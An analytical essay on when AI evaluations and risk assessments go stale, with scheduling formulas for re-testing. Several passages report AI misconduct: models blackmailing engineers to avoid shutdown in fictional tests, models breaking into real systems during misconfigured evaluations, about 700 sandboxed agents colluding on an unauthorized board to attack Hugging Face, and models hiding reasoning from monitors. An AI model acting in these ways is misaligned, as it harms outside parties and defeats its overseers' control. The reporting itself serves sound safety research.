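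The best-known silent change is from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared ChatGPT's behavior in March and June. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recounts that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, with no change of version name. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stop a program from running it as it is, even if the code is correct. The drop therefore didn't prove that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, as many people thought. A person copying the code by hand would hardly have noticed the change, but it would have caused a serious problem for a company that fed the code straight into other software.

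Users also build up expectations about when a system fails. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI more accurate but worsen its users' decisions. For example, a system might answer all of a pharmacist's questions correctly except those about rare drugs, which make up 20%. The pharmacist has learned to look those up, so no errors get through. An update then raises accuracy from 80% to 90% but spreads the remaining errors evenly over all questions. If the pharmacist still looks up only the rare drugs, they catch a fifth of the errors and miss the rest, which make up 8% of all answers.

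*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that after an unannounced change, the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

### Sorting a change

The division of game patches into breaking, impactful and unimpactful changes also works for capability estimates. Judgments about risk and conduct need separate checks, because an update can alter how a model behaves without affecting its skills. These questions sort most changes:

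1. Does the old estimate still apply to anything? If the provider has withdrawn the model, or the task no longer exists in the form that the evaluator tested, the change is breaking and someone has to make a new estimate.
2. Could any plausible improvement or decline alter the decision? A company that needs 95% reliability can ignore a change that might raise success from 20% to 40%. For that company, the change is unimpactful.
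3. Does the system now have a tool, a memory or a source of feedback that it lacked in the test? Treat the change as impactful until a test shows otherwise.
4. Is the token budget larger? This is impactful if the score was still rising at the old budget, and probably unimpactful if it had leveled off.
5. Has the provider trained the model further? Treat this as impactful if the training covered similar tasks. Otherwise it is doubtful, because training for one purpose can affect other skills.
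6. Has only the prompt or the order of steps changed? This is doubtful as well. With the same tools, changing the scaffold barely affected Opus but changed Haiku's score by 26 points.
7. Has a monitoring program detected a change that nobody can explain? This is doubtful until someone has tested the answers.

A small repeat test can settle the doubtful cases. The evaluator picks about 40 tasks from real work and runs both the old and new versions on them, scored the same way. Most of the tasks should be ones the old version sometimes fails, because a test that is too easy can make a big improvement look trivial. In the formula behind Epoch's index, with *a* set to 1, one more unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

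The next step is to count the tasks on which the result changed. *RADE* (2026) measures drift with a similar count, the share of requests for which a system's type of response changes (for example, from answering to refusing). Some results will change even if the system hasn't. If a third of the tasks are coin flips, as METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of a certain length, two runs of an unchanged system will differ on about a sixth of all tasks, or 7 out of 40. Running the old version twice shows how many results change by chance.

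The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose 12 of the 40 results differ, with ten tasks going from failure to success and two from success to failure. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably better. The estimated improvement is 8 tasks out of 40, or 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8 points. Detecting a 10-point improvement with similar confidence would take about 120 tasks.

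If six of the 12 changes are new successes and six are new failures, the average hasn't moved. The evaluator should run each of the six newly failed tasks several more times on both versions. If the old version succeeds in all five attempts at a task and the new version fails all five, performance on that task has almost certainly changed, and a customer who depends on it should treat the update as important whatever the average is.

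After a silent update, the old version is usually gone, so it can be compared with the new one only if someone saved its answers and scores beforehand. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards, which works when customers can choose when to switch. Customers without that choice can still run the saved tasks as soon as a monitoring program raises an alarm.

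## Judging whether a risk assessment survives a new setting

A repeat test can show whether an AI system has become more capable, but not whether it has become more dangerous. A system causes serious harm only if it is capable of the harm, the system or its user acts in a way that leads to it, safeguards fail, and the environment allows real damage. An expert who calls the risk low is judging all four conditions, and those judgments go out of date at different speeds.

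Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing some disaster. If it is, there is a 10% chance that it would act dangerously, a 20% chance that the safeguards would miss this, and a 50% chance that the environment would allow real damage. Multiplying the four gives a risk of 0.02%. If someone switches the safeguards off, the risk rises fivefold. If a new model is certainly capable of the disaster, the risk rises fiftyfold, even if nothing else has changed. The assessment depends most on the smallest probability staying small, because the risk would grow most if that one rose to 100%.

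One model can need two risk assessments. In 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, but only a few trusted partners can use it. A test of what one form can do is good evidence of what the other can do, but a risk assessment of one is not good evidence of the other's risk, because their safeguards and users differ.

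Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. When Anthropic found the gap, it retroactively changed its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, because the earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

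### A forecast that depended on a virology test

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The respondents then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting skills.

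Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025, so the condition for the higher estimate had been met before the study appeared.

This affected the two risk figures differently. An expert's overall estimate is a weighted average,

*r* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*n*,

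where *p* is the chance that AI reaches the capability in time, *c* is the risk if it does and *n* is the risk if it does not. Since *n* can't be negative, *p* can be at most *r* / *c*, which here is 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. An expert who gave both median figures must have thought it at least 80% likely that AI would still fall short in 2028. Once AI had matched the virologists, *p* was 1, and the expert's own figures implied a risk of 1.5%.

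The headline figure of 0.3% was therefore out of date, though the conditional estimate of 1.5% could still be sound. Anyone who knew both figures could correct the first without another survey, but a reader who had seen only the 0.3% could not have known that it depended on a test result.

The 1.5% estimate is hard to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

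There is also reason to doubt that the assessment still holds, because the experts were imagining an achievement that most of them thought was years away. When it came so early, they could have concluded that the danger had arrived early too, or that the test was a less reliable sign of danger than they had assumed. Later evidence gives some support to the second conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial in mid-2025 of how access to language models affects people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also expected that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the risk would be about twice as high.

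The original experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate fell back to about 0.4% with protections on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Anyone using the study today therefore has to check both what AI can do and which of these safeguards are in place and working.

### Good behavior that does not carry over

The alignment training for Claude 4, Anthropic's leading family of models in mid-2025, consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. Alignment training is post-training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents that use tools. In tests using fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The same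 kind of training had become inadequate because people had started using the models in a new way.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less often in three fictional situations, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It originally misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for the good behavior, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1%.

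Training on very different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well as training on test-like situations. It took a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit.

Training on situations similar to those in the fictional test nearly eliminated the bad behavior in that test, but it did not reduce misbehavior in the separate audit. An evaluator who had only the fictional test would have thought the two kinds of training equally good. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone there. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A behavioral test can therefore lose its value as soon as a developer trains a model on something similar, even if the test and the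 setting stay the same.

Details that seem minor can also matter. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies often give their AI assistants custom names, so they should test a model under the name it will have when deployed.

Knowing that two models went through the same alignment training isn't enough either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how an AI should behave. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, even when the alignment training that followed was identical.

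Some of Anthropic's results are more encouraging. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Neither the stories nor the documents were about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and they say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

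Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic in December. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which showed that some carefully designed training can carry over. But assuming without testing that good behavior will survive a change of setting is unwise.

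### Tests that were not simulations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators were wrong about the environment. The evaluators told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found one case from January 2026 only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. A second search of 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

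The false information does not fully explain what the models did. When Anthropic edited a record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. This rate comes from one exercise with the safeguards off, so it is a poor estimate for ordinary use.

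Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in documents about earlier models, so its judgment of how the models tended to behave was still roughly right. But it was wrong about the environment, and a known fault then did real damage. Anthropic also points out that in the four cases, the models only tried to solve the exercises.

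### From one agent to 1,200

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Instead, they communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what Greenblatt and two METR researchers learned from the events of July 7 to 13. The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

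OpenAI could have learned from tests of single agents that one might start such an attack. Suppose one agent in a thousand would do so unprompted. A hundred tests of single agents would have a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of showing no attacks, but among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 70%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,200, an evaluator needs about 3,600 tests with no attacks.

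Even that many tests could not have predicted that 700 agents would join the attack. If one agent in a thousand misbehaves and the agents act independently, about one of the 1,200 should misbehave. Most of the 700 must have joined because of what other agents had written or done. Such an attack dies out if each participant draws in fewer than one other on average, but if the average is above one, it grows until few agents are left to recruit.

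An evaluator could measure part of this by giving a single agent a board full of prewritten messages from imaginary colleagues and counting how often it joins in. But this test would not measure what the group can achieve. The agents worked together for days and could use one another's discoveries, so the group may have been capable of things that no single agent could do.

Tests of whole groups are the obvious remedy, but they provide less evidence than their size suggests, because the agents influence each other. If the correlation between any two agents' behavior is ρ, then *N* agents provide about as much information as

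*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 1,200 counts as about ten. An evaluator would need many separate groups to estimate how often they get out of control.

Whether the agents were isolated therefore mattered more than any estimate of how a single agent behaves. A low rate of misbehavior in single agents would have meant few incidents as long as the agents could not communicate, but that estimate was of little use once they could. A company that starts running many more copies of a model should first check whether the copies can communicate with one another.

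The assessments that existed in July also described older systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined risks from agents inside four companies, including OpenAI, but its assessment period ended on March 16, sixteen weeks before the events that Greenblatt and his colleagues investigated.

### When risk is low because capability is limited

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acts against its developer's intentions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

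Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from several claims. The models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior in all contexts is very unlikely, partly because of Anthropic's experience with earlier models. If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

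Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

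METR's conclusion doesn't depend on settling those doubts, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its tendencies and however weak the monitoring. Anthropic may also have had better evidence about alignment than Jurkovic and colleagues saw, since they based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight.

Anthropic and METR agreed on the risk rating for July, but their reasons imply that it would stay valid for different lengths of time. If the risk is low because of good alignment and working safeguards, a more capable model with the same training and safeguards might be about as safe. A rating based on limited capability would go out of date sooner, because capability changes faster than anything else in the assessment.

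Suppose AI models could cause a catastrophe only once their time horizons were eight times as long as they are now. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would get there in three doublings, or about 11 months. If they needed only twice the current horizon, they would get there in 3.6 months. METR's review appeared 14 weeks after July 15, the last day that Anthropic's report covered, so for the newest models a twofold margin would have been almost gone when the review came out. Nobody knows the real margin, and time horizon is only a rough measure of the capabilities that matter here.

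Growing capability can also weaken the safeguards. Some monitors read a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than an earlier model. In the example at the start of this section, the risk rose fiftyfold when the model was certainly capable of the disaster. If the safeguards also became twice as likely to miss the danger, the risk would rise a hundredfold.

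Developers can also improve alignment training and safeguards, so the risk doesn't have to rise with every model. But rating the next model's risk "low" would require new evidence about those improvements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such evidence is hard to get because there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

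METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in November, with much more access to Anthropic's data. The review covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has tried to state in advance how far its risk assessments extend. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the assessment. Such statements let readers check whether an old conclusion covers a new model, but only if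 someone can still measure what the scope depends on. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached their ceiling, so they could no longer measure how much more capable the next model was.

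## Calculating how often to re-evaluate

A test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the tasks people give it change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how fast this happens. They ran 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and matching court decisions to precedents. They used each model's score on tasks from one period to predict its score on later tasks. The prediction errors grew smoothly as the first score got older, with no age at which a result suddenly became useless.

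The decay was much faster on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems sorted by month of release. Thomas and colleagues used published scores for 28 models on 1,055 problems released over two years. Predictions of the next month's score were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points when based on a one-month-old score, and by 18.7 points when based on a year-old one.

Much of the 8.2 points may be noise, because there were only about 44 problems a month. If a model solves about half of the problems, its scores for any two months will differ by about 8 points on average by chance alone. The growth after that, about one point a month, is more likely to be real. When Thomas and colleagues cut every month to 32 problems, the year-old scores still did worse by about 8 points.

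On the 12 other sets, the errors grew far more slowly. The largest errors grew most, but even the 90th percentile rose by only 2.5 points over four years. An evaluator therefore can't apply the decay rate from one kind of task to another. The direction of the change also varies, as GPT-5.6 did worse on newer tasks when predicting scientific citations but better when answering questions about the news.

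These curves describe fixed models given newer tasks. When a company retrains a model or releases a better one, a judgment can go out of date much faster, and probably not smoothly. But to set a schedule, an evaluator needs the kind of estimate these curves give of how the error grows with the age of the test.

### Steady drift

Suppose a test costs *C*, and *t* months after the test, errors in the judgment are costing *kt* a month. If the evaluator tests every *T* months, the tests cost *C* / *T* a month. The losses between two tests add up to *kT*² / 2, which is *kT* / 2 a month. The total monthly cost is

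*C* / *T* + *kT* / 2.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives *T* = √(2*C* / *k*).

Suppose a company's estimate of a model's success rate drifts by one percentage point a month, about as fast as on LiveCodeBench, and each point of error costs $500 a month. If a test costs $9,000, the best interval is √(18,000 / 500), or 6 months. Noise from small samples doesn't affect this interval, because the noise is as large right after a test as it is months later.

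The formula assumes that losses grow in proportion to time, which isn't always true. The Brier score squares the error, so if the true rate drifts steadily away from the forecast, the loss grows as *at*² for some constant *a*. The best interval is then the cube root of 3*C* / (2*a*). If the true rate wanders at random, the average squared error grows in proportion to time, and the square-root formula still applies.

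### Sudden breaks

Most changes to AI systems come all at once. Suppose breaks, meaning changes that make a judgment wrong, happen at random at an average rate of λ a month. Nobody notices a break until the next test, and until then it costs ℓ a month. When breaks are fairly rare, the chance of one between two tests is about λ*T*, and on average it happens halfway through the interval. The total monthly cost is then about

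*C* / *T* + λℓ*T* / 2,

and the best interval is about √(2*C* / (λℓ)).

Engineers face a similar tradeoff when they schedule machine inspections. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) weighs the cost of inspecting against the expected downtime between a failure and the next inspection. At each inspection, it also recalculates the interval based on the condition of the parts. An AI evaluator can do the same by updating λ after every test.

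If a test costs $10,000, breaks come once every four months on average (λ = 0.25), and an unnoticed break costs $20,000 a month, the formula gives an interval of 2 months. The exact answer is slightly longer, 2.4 months, because a second break does no further harm if the judgment is already wrong. The table gives exact monthly costs for several intervals.

| Months between tests | Cost of tests | Cost of unnoticed breaks | Total |
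|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,300 | $12,300 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $4,300 | $9,300 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $7,400 | $9,900 |
| 6 | $1,700 | $9,600 | $11,300 |

Any interval between 2 and 4 months costs about the same, so there is little point in calculating it precisely. Research on bridges and other structures has found something similar. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, in studies of single components, inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the estimated chance of failure passed a fixed limit cost about as much as the best possible strategy. However, engineers know much more about how steel corrodes than anyone knows about how AI systems change.

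The chance that a judgment still holds after *t* months is *e*^(−λ*t*). It falls to 50% after ln 2 / λ months, or about 2.8 months in this example. This half-life depends only on how often breaks happen, whereas the best interval also depends on how much they cost. If an unnoticed break cost $80,000 a month instead of $20,000, the formula would give an interval of 1 month, but the half-life would still be 2.8 months.

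The formula is misleading when breaks are very frequent, because the testing frequency it gives keeps rising with the break rate. A new judgment stays correct for 1 / λ months on average, so a test can save at most ℓ / λ. With more than two breaks a month, that is less than the $10,000 cost of the test. The company would do better to stop relying on the judgment, or to pay for a version of the model that doesn't change.

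### Safety margins

Some judgments say that a system is still well short of a dangerous level of capability. If capability doubles every *D* months and would have to grow by a factor of *M* to reach that level, the margin lasts

*D* × log₂ *M*

months. The evaluator has to start the next test before then, so the time that testing takes must come off the total. With a doubling time of 4 months and a margin of 2, the margin lasts 4 months. If testing takes two weeks, the next test has to start after about three and a half.

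A better scaffold can immediately use up part of the margin. If it makes the system 1.5 times as capable, it uses up 4 × log₂ 1.5, or about 2.3 months, and leaves 1.7 months until the next test is due. An evaluator who hasn't tested a new scaffold should assume it will use up some of the margin. But this can count the same improvement twice if the doubling time comes from tests in which scaffolds were also improving, because that doubling time already includes some of the gain.

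Measurement error also shortens the interval. If the system could be 1.5 times as capable as the test showed, a cautious evaluator has to subtract another 2.3 months. Together, the two corrections exceed a margin of 2, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

### When the numbers are wrong or unknown

Evaluators rarely know λ. In all 16 test runs reported in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covered five providers and 13 months, language models favored business pitches from founders who went to elite universities. But one of four models changed its pattern of effects within a year while keeping the same name. The providers had no duty to tell the auditor about changes. In the two cases where the researchers could check whether a provider had given the notice it promised, it had not.

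One change in four model-years gives a λ of about 0.02 a month. With the costs from the earlier example, the best interval would be about 7 months. But a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.0005 to 0.12, so the best interval could be anywhere from 3 months to three and a half years.

If breaks happen at a rate of 0.25 a month, as in the example, there is a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) of a year without one. An evaluator who has seen no breaks in a year therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, and could reasonably use it as a cautious starting point.

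Under the square-root formula, moderate errors in λ don't raise the total cost much. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is 25% above the minimum. If the true rate is 100 times the estimate, the interval is ten times as long as it should be, and the total cost is about five times the minimum.

The formula also assumes that breaks are independent of one another, but AI companies often release models close together. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists results for new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI dated November 9, 10, 12 and 17, 2026. Suppose a judgment about the best available system breaks 12 times a year. With the costs used above, the formula gives one test a month. But if the breaks come in four bursts of three, four tests a year would catch them all, as long as each test is run just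 after a burst. The company would have to accept that its judgment may be wrong for a week or two during each burst.

Clustering also affects safety margins, because capability grows in jumps. By METR's central estimates, Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5, so a single release would have exceeded a twofold margin.

Doubling times can also shorten. A margin of 4 lasts 14 months if capability doubles every 7 months, as it did in METR's original trend, but only about 7 months at the recent pace. The evaluator should use the shortest doubling time recent evidence supports, and recheck it well before the margin runs out.

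### Losses too large to average

Minimizing average cost makes sense for a company that can absorb an occasional bad month, but much less sense if one unnoticed break could cause a disaster. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018), a paper on maintaining machines, uses a rule that better suits such cases. It sets the next inspection so that the chance of a failure before then stays below a limit *Q*.

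If breaks happen at a constant rate, the longest acceptable interval is −ln(1 − *Q*) / λ. With *Q* = 5% and λ = 0.25 breaks per month, that is 0.2 months, or about six days. METR's evaluations usually take longer than that, so testing alone could not meet this limit. The company would have to make breaks rarer, for example by keeping the same version of the model and its tools, or keep each changed system away from dangerous work until it passes a test.

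Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a similar rule for decisions about AI in general. An organization chooses in advance how confident it must be that its evidence supports a decision, such as keeping a system in use. Its actual confidence falls as the evidence ages, and it recertifies the system when that confidence drops below the chosen threshold. The threshold should be higher for decisions that affect people's safety than for minor ones.

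As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah suggest that confidence could decay exponentially. If it starts at *c*₀ and decays at a rate of λ per month, recertification is due when it reaches the threshold τ, after ln(*c*₀ / τ) / λ months. With λ = 0.25, confidence falls from 95% to a threshold of 80% in 0.7 months.

But exponential decay to zero doesn't fit Srivastava and Sah's own description, in which confidence falls to what it would have been without the evidence. If that level is 50%, only the remaining 45 points decay, and confidence takes 1.6 months to reach 80%, more than twice as long as with decay to zero. Srivastava and Sah say that they didn't derive the exponential curve and that real decay is often discontinuous. The threshold is the more useful part of the proposal, because an organization has to decide how much doubt it will accept before anyone has an interest in the answer.

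### Combining a schedule with triggers

Re-evaluating only on a fixed schedule wastes effort when nothing has changed and is too slow when a lot has, as the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out. The report suggests triggers for an early re-evaluation, including a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of an important assumption. Triggers alone aren't enough, though, because some changes happen without any visible event.

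According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), under DO-330, a standard for software tools used in aviation, a relevant change invalidates earlier approval until the applicant shows that the approval still holds. The paper proposes the same default for documents about AI systems. Each document would list the events that invalidate it, set a maximum time between reviews and name the person responsible for starting a review.

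To use triggers, an evaluator has to know what each judgment depends on. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that records the exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and test conditions behind each piece of evidence. Each entry has a review date, triggers where the stakes are high, and an expiry date if necessary. It also records how much the evidence depends on each part of the system. A small change to a part that doesn't matter requires no action, while other changes lead to human review, a new test or a stronger response.

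*When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that evaluators can often reuse an evaluation's tasks and scoring methods even when they need new evidence about the model's answers. Reuse can make tests cheaper, which shortens the best interval between them. If it cuts the cost of a test from $10,000 to $2,500, the best interval in the earlier example falls from 2 months to 1.

The approach that uses the fewest resources is often to run a small check frequently and do a full evaluation only when the result changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such policy, in which a developer runs automated benchmarks, for instance after a training run, and does a further risk assessment if they show important new capabilities or a material improvement.

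Suppose the company in the earlier example runs a $100 check four times a month. The check catches 90% of breaks the first time it runs after them and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. Every alarm leads to a full evaluation, which also reveals any earlier break that the check missed. The monthly costs are roughly:

- $400 for the checks
- $2,250 for full evaluations after real breaks
- $800 for full evaluations after false alarms
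- $560 for losses in the days before the check catches a break
- $1,640 for losses from breaks that the check misses

The total is about $5,700, compared with about $9,100 for the best fixed schedule. But the saving depends on false alarms being rare. The total rises to about $8,000 if the check raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and to about $11,700 at 20%, which is more than the company would spend without the check.

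Frequent checks can produce several false alarms a year even when the rate per check is low. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate produces an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the average to about one in eight years if the noise is independent from week to week. It would also delay catching a real break by at least a week, which may be too long if the break is dangerous.

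A quick check can also miss changes because its tasks are too easy. The four models that ARC Prize listed between November 9 and 17 all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its three tests, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 ranged from 92.5% to 95.8%. A check based on ARC-AGI-1 would have shown no change when one of these models replaced another.

The cheap check misses 0.025 breaks a month, so the company still needs a date for the next full evaluation even if there is no alarm. Putting that rate into the formula for sudden breaks gives about 6 months. Thomas and colleagues suggest that future evaluation systems could determine when existing scores have gone stale and then collect the most informative new data. Nobody seems to have tested such a system on judgments about changing AI models.

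### Weighing old and new forecasts

Anyone combining several people's forecasts of the same event has to decide how much the older ones should count. The forecasting website Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts when it calculates its community prediction. This keeps the prediction current, but weighting recent forecasts too heavily leaves too few to average out individual mistakes. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) discusses ways to balance recency and crowd size.

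If events that make old forecasts useless happen at a constant rate, a forecast's weight should shrink exponentially with its age. The formula for sudden breaks also assumes a constant rate. In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025) compared exponential weights with a method that looks for the breaks. For each point at which opinion might have changed, the method calculates the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. It then weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the most recent change.

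On 650 Metaculus questions, the new method lowered the median forecast's Brier score from 0.143 with equal weights to 0.137. This improvement is small but consistent enough that it is unlikely to be luck. Using only the latest 20% of forecasts was no better than equal weights, and exponential weights were worse, at 0.151.

The exponential weights probably did badly because they shrank so fast. A forecast lost half its weight after about seven newer ones arrived, so the result was about as noisy as the median of 20 forecasts, even though the average question had nearly 900 forecasts. Slower decay would have brought the result closer to the ordinary median, which did better. An old forecast is still useful when nothing important has changed, and discarding it only adds noise.

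With test scores too, relying only on recent data makes an estimate more current but noisier. On LiveCodeBench, where scores drifted a lot, Thomas and colleagues found that the latest month's score predicted the next month's with 45% less error than the average of all earlier months. On their other tasks, the latest score had only 20% less error than that average, and methods that combined it with older scores did better, with the best having 38% less error.

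Which scores to use also depends on the purpose of the prediction. On those other tasks, the latest month's scores predicted each model's score more accurately than the overall average did, but they were worse for choosing the best of several models. Much of their advantage came from changes that affected all the models alike, such as a month of harder tasks, and these don't change which model is best. Over longer periods, though, old averages can hide a real change in ranking. On a test of sorting scientific papers, choosing by the overall average meant picking a Llama model for all 11 years predicted, although a Qwen model was the best in ten of them.

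### AI forecasters that can run every day

Human forecasts go out of date partly because new ones are expensive. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried a commercial AI forecaster in July 2026. Estimating the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040 took five minutes and cost $8. He compared this with paying a team of human superforecasters tens of thousands of dollars for weeks of research. Asking the AI forecaster the same question every day for a year would cost about $2,900.

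The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as skilled people on short-term questions. In the latest Metaculus comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The bots could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the professionals, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

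Choosing a good bot matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots was about 12 points behind the professionals, and the four best individual forecasters were all human.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July, when it found that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. But it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warned that its method of extending the comparison to new questions "grows less reliable over time". The comparison had become partly out of date, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall.

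Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI forecasters tied to market prices will change their forecasts whenever the market moves. In *Not So Fast*, it describes a case in which superforecasters hardly changed their forecast because the Federal Reserve had given no actual signal, and they were right. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its objection matters for anyone who uses a daily AI forecast to trigger re-evaluation, because a forecast that follows every swing in the market will raise many false alarms.

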